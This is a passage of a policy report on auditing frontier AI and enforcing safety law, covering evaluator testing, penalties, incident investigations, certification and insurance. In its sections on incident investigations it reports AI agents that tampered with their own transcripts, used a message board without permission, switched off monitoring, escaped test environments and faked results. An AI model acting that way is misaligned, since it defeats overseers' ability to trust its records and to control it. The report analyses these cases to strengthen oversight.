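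Candidates will try harder when they know they are taking a test. The regulator could judge their usual work more accurately by planting faults in copies of a few documents and adding them to a real audit, with the developer's agreement, then revealing them before the auditor signs its report. It would need to keep an exact list of the planted faults, or one might end up as a finding against an innocent developer. It would also have to replace its test files regularly, because candidates will tell one another about the faults.

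### Repeat audits and comparisons between laboratories

Planted faults show only whether evaluators find problems the regulator thought of. In a blind repeat audit, a second team examines the same preserved evidence without seeing the first team's report. The overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how much both teams missed.

Suppose Ferncliff finds 12 faults in a developer's records and the second team finds 10, six of which are the same. The second team found half of Ferncliff's 12, so its detection rate is about 50%, and its 10 faults imply a total of about 20. The teams found 16 different faults, so about four probably remain. This calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will tend to catch the obvious ones, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate, so the number of missed faults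 is probably more than four.

For standard measurements, it is cheaper to have many laboratories test the same thing and compare their results. This is called *proficiency testing*, and ISO/IEC 17043 sets rules for the organisations that run it. The organiser often gives each laboratory a *z-score*, which is its result minus the reference value, divided by the spread the organiser considers acceptable. A laboratory must usually investigate if its z-score is above 3 or below −3. In the first joint exercise between national AI institutes, Singapore initially scored 89.9% on a mathematics benchmark. With a reference value of 95% and an acceptable spread of 1.5 points (both illustrative), its z-score would have been (89.9 − 95) / 1.5 = −3.4, low enough to trigger the search that found the software problem.

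This works less well for tests of dangerous abilities, where the highest score may come from the best elicitation. Organisers should treat an unusually high score as a possible discovery and ask the other laboratories to reproduce it from the logs.

### Licensing early or late

Licensing evaluators early can entrench poor methods. If California had approved evaluators in 2025 for their skill with SWE-bench Verified, it would have rewarded expertise in a test that OpenAI abandoned as faulty in February 2026. Early licensing also tends to favour existing organisations, which help write the criteria and already have the experience they require. With so few evaluators, excluding even two or three good newcomers could noticeably reduce the number of audits.

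Waiting to license auditors also has risks. Illinois's first audits will happen whether or not anyone has checked the auditors, and early reports will influence what later auditors consider normal. New York did not license its hiring auditors, and one result was audits of random numbers. It is also hard to withdraw work from a weak firm once several clients depend on it.

Most of the harm from early licensing comes from broad, permanent licences based on experience. A regulator could register all evaluators now and reserve compulsory audits for those that pass a practical test in the subject they want to work on. Ferncliff could qualify to test filters in its first year and work alongside an accounting firm on an Illinois audit until it passed a test on company records. Approval might last two years, but the methods could be revised at any time, and new applicants could take the test every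 few months.

This would require a regulator with enough specialists to build the tests, and creating 50 realistic faults in each subject is a lot of work. States and countries could share that work more easily than they could agree on a single licence. If California accepted results from a test run in Europe, and the AI Office accepted California's, Ferncliff would have to prove its skill only once, even if each government kept its own rules on independence.

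## From a finding to an enforced rule

Suppose Ferncliff passes its tests and joins an accounting firm on an Illinois audit in 2028. The developer has reported that four of the 2,000 disguised requests it sent to its filter got through, but Ferncliff counts 40 in the log. This finding has to hold up through eight steps before the developer pays a penalty. At each step the developer can raise objections, and Ferncliff needs good records to answer them.

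| Step | What happens | What Ferncliff needs to have kept |
|---|---|---|
| Draft report | Ferncliff describes the discrepancy and decides whether it is a material deviation | The log, the exact versions of the model and filter, and its written reasons |
| Company reply | The developer argues, for example, that the grader misread 36 harmless answers | The 40 answers, the grader's output and every dated draft |
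| Redaction | The developer removes secrets and justifies each removal | A list of what the redactions hide and whether it affects the conclusion |
| Delivery | The Attorney General and the emergency management agency get the redacted copy | An index showing officials which records to ask for |
| Publication | The developer posts a summary and the redacted report | The full report, to check the summary against |
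| Order to correct | An authority with the power to do so orders a repair | The old version and some unused test requests, for a retest |
| Penalty | The Attorney General sues, and the amount depends on severity | Dates, and evidence of who knew about the 40 |
| Court challenge | The developer attacks the method or the handling of the evidence | Test code, settings, validation record and a list of who handled each file |

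The developer can make these records hard to keep. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the developer may restrict the auditor from taking notes, copying files or removing them. It must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as a frontier model is in use plus five years, but this requirement does not cover the log behind the report. To work around these limits, Ferncliff could calculate a *hash* of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and list the hashes in its report. If the developer later produced a log showing four successes, its hash would not match the one in the report, showing that it was not the file Ferncliff had read.

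A company's reply can correct mistakes, but it also lets the company repair its documents before anyone reads the criticism. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's case that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that a staff survey provided little evidence for this claim, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic was expected to revise its report, so METR published both its original review and an updated one, and recommended the original. Without the original review, readers might not have known how weak the first version of Anthropic's report was.

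An evaluator can also make its evidence easier to trace. In its March review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, METR listed public and nonpublic evidence separately, so an official could see which parts to request from the company.

The Illinois Act lets the Attorney General seek civil penalties, but Latham & Watkins mentions no power to order a repair. The Attorney General could still make a repair a condition of a settlement. At trial, Illinois courts would admit expert evidence based on a new scientific method only if the method was generally accepted in its field. Few frontier tests could meet that standard yet. Comparing a log with a published number requires no new scientific method, so the first successful cases will probably be about records.

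### How companies respond to outside findings

Few findings come close to reaching a court. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) looked for public evidence that anyone had acted on evaluation findings. It collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, containing 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

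The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of the 211 findings, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set beforehand. For each of the 179, they looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding. They found none for 154 (86%).

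The true rate of inaction could be much lower than 86%, because the 154 warnings counted as ignored may include some that led a developer to retrain its model quietly or to announce a fix without crediting the evaluator. But a silent repair is of limited use for enforcement, because a regulator can't tell that it happened and a second evaluator doesn't know what to retest.

Governments did little more. The researchers found some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action. They compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and following up would help. A law could, for example, give a developer 30 days to fix a problem, dispute the finding or explain why it accepts the risk, and require a second test of any fix. This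 would put the company's answer on record, though it would not settle every dispute.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic published its *Risk Report*, which covers the risks from its models up to 15 July. The report makes eight numbered claims about *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. It claims, for example, that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice.

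METR published its assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe had been low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They did not think Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training justified the same confidence, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

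METR's reason for agreeing matters more than its agreement. If a model is safe because it can't do much harm, that reassurance disappears as later models become more capable. Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility that capabilities and tendencies change suddenly as models grow.

This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but did neither.

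No authority had to respond to the review, no public body had commissioned it, and no law required Anthropic to answer it. California's Attorney General could have examined it for a breach of SB 53, but METR had agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, so the review did not show that Anthropic had made a false statement about risk. Relying on weak evidence would be a breach only if Anthropic's compliance framework promised something stronger. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a complaint by Nathan Calvin of Encode that the framework has no binding provisions on internal deployments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, even proof that Anthropic could not monitor its own agents might not establish a breach.

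METR's May and November reviews of the risk from automated research had a similar result. METR agreed that the risk was low but questioned parts of Anthropic's assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. The companies had no right to approve that report, but METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot assessment for robust accountability.

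Cotra (2026), one of the outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face, doubts in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that auditors can do much more yet. She argues that companies don't make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. This is a strong objection to certifying that a model is safe, but a weaker one to requiring developers to produce adequate evidence. If a law required developers to support their claims about risk and put the burden of proof on them, a finding like METR's could be grounds for action even though METR agreed that the risk was low.

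### Investigating incidents

Investigating an incident takes different skills from testing a model or auditing a company. The investigator starts with something that went wrong and works back to its cause, often using records made for other purposes.

The inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face is the best example so far. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they agreed with OpenAI on 29 July to answer seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions the models had, and whether the models hid their actions or worked together. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of one of its models for the analysis.

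The agreement excluded much of what a regulator would want to know, such as whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the planned repairs were good enough. OpenAI could also redact any nonpublic information except the general scope and terms of the inquiry.

The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, along with 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used without permission. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, but they later got a larger set chosen by a simpler search. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript each came from. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant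 activity. Any investigator who depends on a company to supply records could use this method.

Even complete records would not have been fully reliable, because the agents had tampered with them. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, though all the falsifications the investigators found were small experiments. Auditors usually treat logs as their best evidence, so developers should store them where the model can't change them. The investigators also had to use GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They saw no sign that it had lied to them but could not rule that out.

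On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report and the investigators published a 91-page one. By then OpenAI had slowed frontier development to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). In September, Curi reports, it identified six more incidents and proposed a voluntary system for reporting them, with outside auditors for complex cases. These are substantial responses, but no authority ordered them, and Platformer points out that OpenAI did not have to publish so much detail. California's lawsuit in November was about what OpenAI had told the public, and nobody has a duty to check whether the repairs worked.

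Preparing for an outside inquiry can also help a company find more in its own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company came across the records of its fourth break-in while assembling files to share with METR.

METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The researchers would need to run the models involved and examine their training data, neither of which was possible in the OpenAI inquiry.

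The National Transportation Safety Board, a permanent US agency, investigates transport accidents but can't fine anyone. The Secretary of Transportation must answer its recommendations in writing within 90 days. People suing for damages can't use the board's accident reports as evidence, which makes it easier for witnesses to speak openly. An AI equivalent could protect its conclusions in the same way while leaving the original logs available to prosecutors. If the logs were protected too, a company might cooperate with the investigation mainly to keep them out of court.

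### Whether the fines deter

If a company cares only about money, it will break a rule when doing so saves more than the expected penalty:

expected penalty = chance of detection × fine

Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Suppose a developer saves $10 million each time it skips tests it had promised. Even if the state always caught it and imposed the maximum fine, the developer would come out $9 million ahead the first time and $7 million ahead the next. With a 20% chance of detection, the expected penalty for a first violation is $200,000.

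The result could change if a court counted each skipped test as a separate violation. Four violations would cost up to $10 million ($1 million + 3 × $3 million), enough to cancel the saving if detection were certain. If the state had only a 20% chance of discovering them, it would take 18 violations to cancel the saving. The number of violations a court finds may therefore affect deterrence more than the maximum fine for each one.

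The EU's AI Act sets the maximum fine at the higher of 3% of a company's worldwide turnover and €15 million for general-purpose models, and at the higher of 7% and €35 million for banned uses of AI. The table treats a euro as a dollar, and its last two columns show how likely detection would have to be for the maximum fine to cancel a $10 million saving.

| Rule | Maximum fine at $500 million revenue | Maximum fine at $20 billion revenue | Detection needed at $500 million | Detection needed at $20 billion |
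|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million | Over 100% | Over 100% |
| Illinois and New York, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | Over 100% | Over 100% |
| Illinois and New York, later violations | $3 million | $3 million | Over 100% | Over 100% |
| EU, general-purpose models | $15 million | $600 million | 67% | 1.7% |
| EU, banned uses | $35 million | $1.4 billion | 29% | 0.7% |

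An authority will often impose less than the maximum, so these percentages are too low. Detection is also uncertain. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's safeguards that became public when the company disclosed it in its August risk report.

Regulators should encourage developers to report their own violations, and higher maximum fines make that easier. If a developer faces a 5% chance of detection and a $600 million fine, its expected penalty is $30 million, so it gains by confessing if the regulator promises to charge less than that. Under Illinois's $1 million maximum, the expected penalty at the same chance of detection is only $50,000, so the state can offer little incentive to confess.

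An order to stop selling a model can cost a company far more than a fine. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so a one-day suspension could outweigh the $10 million saving. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the suspension would have to last just over a week. The actual losses would be somewhat smaller, because some customers would wait and the company would save on computing.

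A published finding may lead customers to leave even without an enforcement order. If 2% of them left the smaller company for a year, it would lose about $10 million in revenue. But customers have to read and understand the finding first, which is harder if the company has redacted most of the evidence.

Liability for harm has no fixed maximum, so it matters most where a breach could injure many people. Victims can't sue under the Illinois Act, though they may have claims under other laws. Liability is a weak deterrent for catastrophic risk, because a company can't pay more than it owns and a lawsuit comes only after the harm.

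### Powers that already exist

A US law against deceiving consumers covers AI companies of any size. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used it against false claims about AI performance. In 2025 it accused Workado of advertising a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text. It also acted against IntelliVision for claiming that its face-recognition software had no racial or gender bias. DoNotPay, which had never tested whether its "robot lawyer" was as good as a human one, paid $193,000 after the FTC acted against it.

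These cases are easier to bring than one about catastrophic risk because the FTC expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. The FTC only needs to prove that the company had no good evidence for what it told customers, not that the product is dangerous. If a developer advertises constant monitoring of its agents, an evaluator's report that half of them went unmonitored could be enough to start a case.

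The FTC's power has limits. It applies to what a company tells the public, so a developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can order the company to stop and then seek over $50,000 for each violation of that order.

The FTC is now investigating frontier developers. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the commission had confirmed sending the subpoenas as part of an investigation that began in the summer. Later that month, the commission also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. An investigation isn't a finding that either company broke the law, but unlike METR, the FTC can compel answers.

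State consumer law can be harsher. California's unfair-competition law, which the state is using against OpenAI, allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each misled customer as a violation, a company with millions of users could reach 4,000 violations, which would carry penalties of up to $10 million.

In the EU, the Commission can fine a company or order it to withdraw a model. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must tell the company its provisional findings and hear the company's reply. The company can then challenge the fine in the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The risk of an increase gives companies a reason not to appeal automatically.

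### Powers that legislators have proposed

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major AI proposals, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. California's government sets out its own recommendations in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

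| Proposal | Status | What it would add | Main weakness for enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Proposed; not law | A federal regulator able to block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Proposed; not law | Approval before the release of an advanced model | Internal use can be dangerous before release |
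| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for models' unintended actions; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would take 18 months to start |
| California's November recommendations | Recommendations; the legislature would have to act | State standards, mandatory outside testing, emergency shutdown, possible caps on AI that designs its successors | The state would need far more technical staff |

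The federal proposals would fix the problem in METR's case by giving someone the authority to act. But to block a "dangerous" model, a regulator would still need a definition of danger that its evidence could satisfy. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act. Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's leaked draft bill a variation on that Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others, and objects that it would override a lot of state law.

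Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry body, inspired by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, that would test models before deployment. The Authority can fine American stockbrokers or expel them from the business, but only because federal law requires most of them to belong to it. Without a similar law, an AI company could leave the industry body if it disliked a result.

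California's recommendations, published on 18 November, would change more of the existing system. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, so developers would no longer write all their own rules. Companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, whereas the Illinois audit is annual. They would also need verified plans to contain and shut down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

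A shutdown power would put unusual pressure on evaluators. A court can wait months for a complete record, but an official deciding whether to shut down a model may have one test result and a few hours. If the result is wrong, a 14-day shutdown could cost the company with $20 billion in revenue about $770 million in sales. The legislature could let the state act on a single serious finding but make the order expire after a few days unless a second team reproduced the result. The first team would then need to save the exact model version, settings and logs during the test so it could hand them over on the day of the order.

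## Whether evaluation capacity gives firms a competitive advantage

Fines and shutdown orders give developers a reason not to get caught. If testing also helped them beat their competitors, they would have a reason to test without waiting for a regulator and would pay for more of the evaluators that enforcement needs.

Testing may give a company an advantage in several different ways. It may improve the product by letting the company fix faults before customers run into them. Proof of testing may win over customers who can't judge the product themselves. A law that requires expensive testing may also keep out smaller rivals. Better products and honest proof can benefit the public as well as the company, but a company that gains only because its rivals can't afford an audit may not have made anyone safer.

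### When a certificate tells customers something

Suppose a certificate from an outside auditor brings a firm $5 million in extra profit, before subtracting the cost of getting it. A careful firm, which already keeps good logs and tests its filters, can get the certificate for $2 million. A careless firm would have to spend $8 million, because it would need to repair its product and build the controls it lacks. The careful firm would gain $3 million and the careless firm would lose $3 million, so only the careful firm gets certified. Customers can then tell the two apart without testing anything themselves.

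Now suppose auditors compete for clients by asking fewer questions, and the careless firm's cost falls to $3 million. It now gains $2 million by buying a certificate, so both firms buy one, and customers can't use the certificate to tell the careful firm from the careless one. Customers who notice this will stop paying extra for it, but neither firm may want to be the only one without a certificate, so the two could go on spending a combined $5 million.

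A certificate separates the firms only while its value lies between their costs, so it can also fail by becoming too valuable. If large buyers insisted on it and its value rose to $10 million, the careless firm would be willing to spend $8 million to get it. That would be a good outcome if the firm spent the money on repairs, but not if it hired consultants to tidy its paperwork.

An audit can also deter careless firms by failing them. If an audit costs every firm $2 million and passing is worth $5 million, a careless firm can expect to gain from applying only if its chance of passing is above 40%. Auditors would therefore have to fail careless firms at least 60% of the time to deter them. New York's hiring law set no minimum impact ratio, so no employer could fail its audit for having a biased tool.

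Careful firms should therefore want strict auditors across the whole market, even though each firm would find a lenient auditor more convenient.

### Better products and the record of ISO 9001

For AI, most of the evidence that testing improves products comes from individual cases. METR's discovery that an agent could switch off Anthropic's monitoring gave the company a specific flaw to fix. The Colorado trial showed that an assistant saved no time even though its users liked it, which a seller would want to know before its customers did. But these cases don't show that companies that test more also earn more.

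Economists have studied that question for ISO 9001, an older international standard for quality management. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared Californian companies that adopted the standard with similar companies that did not, nearly 1,000 in all. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business, and those that survived grew faster in sales and employment than the surviving non-adopters. Quality Digest's *Exploring the Value of Independent Third-Party Certification* (2012) reports that smaller companies gained the most, but the article comes from LRQA, a company that sells certification.

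Matching makes the comparison fairer but can't remove every difference between the companies. Well-run companies may be more likely to seek a certificate and would have grown faster anyway. A company may also seek certification because it has already found a large customer that requires it. Even if the certificate caused the growth, it may have attracted customers rather than improved the product.

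*Quality Management Standards, Institutionalization and Organizational Implications* (Lo and Yeung, 2018) gives a reason to suspect this. The study examines what happens to certified firms as a certificate becomes common. It uses data from 1988 to 2006 to compare listed American manufacturers that adopted the ISO 9000 family of standards (which includes ISO 9001) with similar companies in the same industries.

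Companies' sales after certification were higher where more of their industry had already certified. Each additional ten percentage points of the industry went with about $90 million more in sales, about 5% of the average company's sales before certification. But efficiency was worse for companies that certified later, with return on assets 0.6 percentage points lower for each year. Stock-market value relative to assets also fell, which the researchers had not expected, while chief executives' pay rose.

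Lo and Yeung explain that once a certificate is common, customers start to require it. Companies then buy it to stay on approved supplier lists and put less effort into the improvements it was meant to bring. The study shows that later adopters did worse on this measure, not that certification itself reduced efficiency. It can't rule out other changes over those years, and it covers large manufacturers, not software companies. The result is still a warning for ISO/IEC 42001, which also certifies how a company manages AI, not how well its products work.

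### What buyers ask for

The AI certificate closest to a product test is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents launched in 2025 by a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). It has more than 50 controls and requires an annual audit and quarterly technical retests. LRQA, which sells related services, names UiPath, Intercom and ElevenLabs as early adopters.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser, a more independent source, thinks the clearest reason for a company to get the certificate would be demand from buyers, though adopting early may also help build trust. But AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so a seller decides which products to certify, with which tools and data. A buyer may be using a different version from the one audited. Zeltser advises buyers to check what the audit covered and to ask for the latest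 quarterly results.

The seller also chooses its auditor. Zeltser writes that auditors compete for repeat business on SOC 2, a widely used report on a software company's security controls, and that promises of "fast and easy" audits have threatened the report's credibility. Choosing an auditor that makes such promises lowers the careless firm's cost from $8 million to $3 million.

For frontier models, there is more prediction than evidence about what buyers will demand. In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026), Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, says that large businesses might demand audits before they buy models, and that investors might demand them to avoid unknown risks. If a developer went public, failing to hire auditors could also expose it to shareholder lawsuits after an accident. These incentives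 are plausible, but Brundage founded his institute to promote audits, and AIUC is one of its funders.

Companies that sell AI testing are finding customers. The UK government estimated in 2024 that 524 companies in the country supplied AI assurance (testing, auditing and related services), that they added about £1 billion to the economy, and that the market could exceed £6.5 billion by 2035. The government made this forecast while trying to promote the industry. The figures measure what the sellers earn and don't show whether their customers gained any sales.

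A public agency could create stronger demand by making tests a condition of its contracts. It would need to specify the product version, the test and the pass mark, because a contract that requires only "a recognised AI certificate" would favour the company that found the cheapest one.

### Insurance tied to testing

Insurance could make testing profitable for companies whose customers never ask about it. S&P Global reported in February 2026 that AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American had asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for claims involving AI. As such exclusions spread, specialists are selling separate cover. *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a policy for smaller firms whose ordinary cyber and liability insurance may not cover what their AI agents do.

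A separate policy encourages testing only if its price or availability depends on the results. AIUC's launch announcement in Insurance Journal (2025) says the company offers better terms to systems that do well in its audits. Its co-founder, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk". The voice company ElevenLabs was the first to get a policy backed by AIUC-1. InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* says that the certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks and that "leading insurers", which it does not name, offered the cover because of it.

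All of these claims come from companies selling the certificate, the insurance or the insured product, and none of the claims shows that certified agents cause fewer losses. The number of simulated attacks is also hard to interpret without knowing how many succeeded and how different they were from one another.

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if a certified agent failed. That is an incentive to be strict, but its strength depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears rather than passes to other insurers. The best evidence would be several years of claims for certified and uncertified agents doing similar work.

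A discount may also be too small to pay for much testing. A 25% discount on a $200,000 premium saves a company $50,000, far less than the $300,000 or more that Brundage and colleagues estimate for their most basic frontier audit. Insurance gives companies a stronger reason to test when insurers won't cover them without a test and customers won't buy from uninsured companies.

Insurers also have little financial interest in harm above a policy's limit. An insurer that has sold $10 million of cover pays $10 million whether the damage is $10 million or $10 billion. It has good reason to test whether an AI customer-service agent invents refunds, but much less reason to pay for an expensive study of biological weapons.

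### What happened after the EU's data-protection law

The evidence that costly rules can favour large companies comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU began to enforce in May 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising. In the week after enforcement began, websites' use of these suppliers fell by 15% for EU residents. Websites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, so concentration in the supplier market rose by 17%.

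Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, in *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, followed over 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration rose and most suppliers lost market share. Websites whose audiences were outside the EU cut back too, although the law did not apply to them.

Neither study shows that large suppliers wanted the law. The studies also don't measure the value of privacy, so they don't show that it was a bad law. The effects may also fade. Johnson and colleagues found that the overall changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, though they persisted in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely.

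Estimates of the effect on profits are less stable. A working paper, *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), found that profits fell by 8% at companies exposed to the GDPR, and by almost twice as much at small technology companies, while large technology companies were relatively unaffected. In the published version, Frey and Presidente (2024) put the fall in technology companies' profits at 2.1%, with no fall in sales. The two figures cover different groups of companies, but the change is a reason not to use either to predict the cost of AI audits.

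The websites' behaviour is more relevant to AI. A website can't easily check how each supplier handles personal data, so a well-known name seems safer. Companies that buy AI could likewise choose a famous developer because they can't judge an unknown one. A strict and readable certificate would help a small developer show that its product is as safe as a famous developer's, but a certificate that nobody trusts would only add to its costs.

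### What audits cost small developers

Much of an audit's cost doesn't depend on the size of the company. A $1 million audit costs 0.005% of annual revenue for a developer that brings in $20 billion and 10% for one that brings in $10 million. The three state laws limit this burden on smaller developers by reserving their heavier duties for those with more than $500 million in revenue. Mert Demirer, who has studied the GDPR's effect on companies' use of data, similarly said in an MIT Sloan article that policymakers may want to exempt firms by size if they can.

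But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors could train a frontier model before it had any customers, and the Illinois audit duty would not apply to it. A threshold based on computing power would cover that company while exempting most small developers. In June 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed mandatory outside testing for models above such a threshold, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

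A small developer that the law exempts may still need an audit because its customers or insurer want one. A public test facility could reduce the cost. If 20 developers share a test that costs $2 million to design and validate, each pays $100,000, and buyers can compare their results. The facility could also lend developers secure computers and specialists. It should charge the same fee whether a product passes or fails.

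Governments can also stop asking for the same evidence in different forms. Christoph recommends a standard summary of evaluations that regulators in several countries can read, so that a developer does not have to prepare a separate package for each. If each package cost $500,000, packages for five countries would cost $2.5 million. One shared package with $50,000 of local additions for each country would cost $750,000. Large developers would save money too, but the saving would matter more to small ones.

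### Why companies support audit laws

OpenAI endorsed California's two audit bills, along with a state bill on children's use of companion chatbots and another on biological threats, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. The Assembly committee reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois audit law. Anthropic had also backed SB 53, which several trade groups opposed or asked to change.

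The innocent explanation is that these companies think the risks are serious and want everyone to take the same precautions. Ticong's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* reports that Anthropic argued the bill would stop rivals from dropping their safety commitments to gain an edge, and pointed out that it already followed practices of the kind the bill required. That fact also supports a self-interested explanation, because a law that requires what a company already does costs its rivals more than it costs the company. Supporting a mild law may also help prevent a harsher one. The maximum penalty in SB 53 had fallen from $10 million to $1 million by the time the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed Anthropic among the bill's supporters.

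Both explanations can be true. OpenAI's support for the California audit bills is weak evidence for either, because the bills place duties on auditors and a state agency, so OpenAI gave up almost nothing by supporting them. The Illinois law requires audits of developers, but an annual audit is a tiny expense for OpenAI or Anthropic. A company's support for provisions that could hurt it would be better evidence.

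| Provision | A company mainly concerned with safety would | A company mainly concerned with its rivals would | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to block an unsafe release | Support it even when its own model is at risk | Support it until it delays its own model | Amodei proposes such a power, but no American law has put this to the test |
| Relief for small developers | Accept exemptions and help pay for shared testing | Want the same fixed costs for everyone | Both companies backed Illinois's law with its $500 million threshold; Anthropic also proposes public or pooled funding for evaluators |
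| Choice of auditor | Accept one that somebody else assigns | Insist on choosing its own | Illinois lets developers choose, so neither company has had to accept an assigned auditor |
| Federal law | Accept it as a minimum that states can exceed | Want it to replace stricter state laws | OpenAI wants mandatory national rules; Anthropic's leaked draft would override a lot of state law |

The evidence on small developers counts against the theory that OpenAI and Anthropic want to crush start-ups. Less can be inferred from it about their motives towards other large developers, which the Illinois threshold does not protect.

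The Business Software Alliance, which opposed the California bills, also has mixed motives. It was right that AI auditing is immature, but it also prefers impact assessments and risk-management programmes, which companies can carry out themselves. Because SB 813 makes some audits relevant evidence in court, the Alliance feared that companies would feel pressure to buy them as a legal defence. It wanted the law to say that the lack of an audit can't by itself establish negligence. Most of its members would be customers for audits and would prefer not to need them, but one member, the accounting firm EY, could earn money from AI audits.

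### The penalty for candour

A company that tests more will find more faults, and if it publishes them it may look worse than a company that tests little. Suppose a careful developer's model has 50 serious faults and the developer's tests find 80% of them. A careless developer's model has 100, and that developer's tests find 20%. If both publish everything they find, the careful developer reports 40 faults and the careless one reports 20. After both repair what they found, the careful developer's model has 10 faults left and the careless developer's has 80.

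Anthropic found the last of its four break-ins only by going back through its records. A company that had not searched would have had nothing to disclose. Anthropic's report of an eleven-month gap in its safeguards led to a headline about switched-off bioweapon filters. Nobody has measured whether such disclosures drive away a developer's customers, but some of the employers that paid for hiring audits in New York kept the results private, evidently because they thought publishing them would do more harm than good.

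In theory, customers could solve this by assuming the worst about any company that publishes nothing. Even a company with mediocre results would then gain by publishing them. This works only if customers know that the company has results to publish, and in New York they had no way of knowing.

Regulators can make disclosing faults less damaging to a developer by requiring every developer to search for the same kinds of fault and to publish how much effort it put into the search. A developer might then report 40 faults found in 2,000 hours of expert testing, 38 of them repaired, and readers could compare this with a rival's 20 faults in 100 hours. Lower penalties for self-reported faults would also help.

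### When testing delays a release

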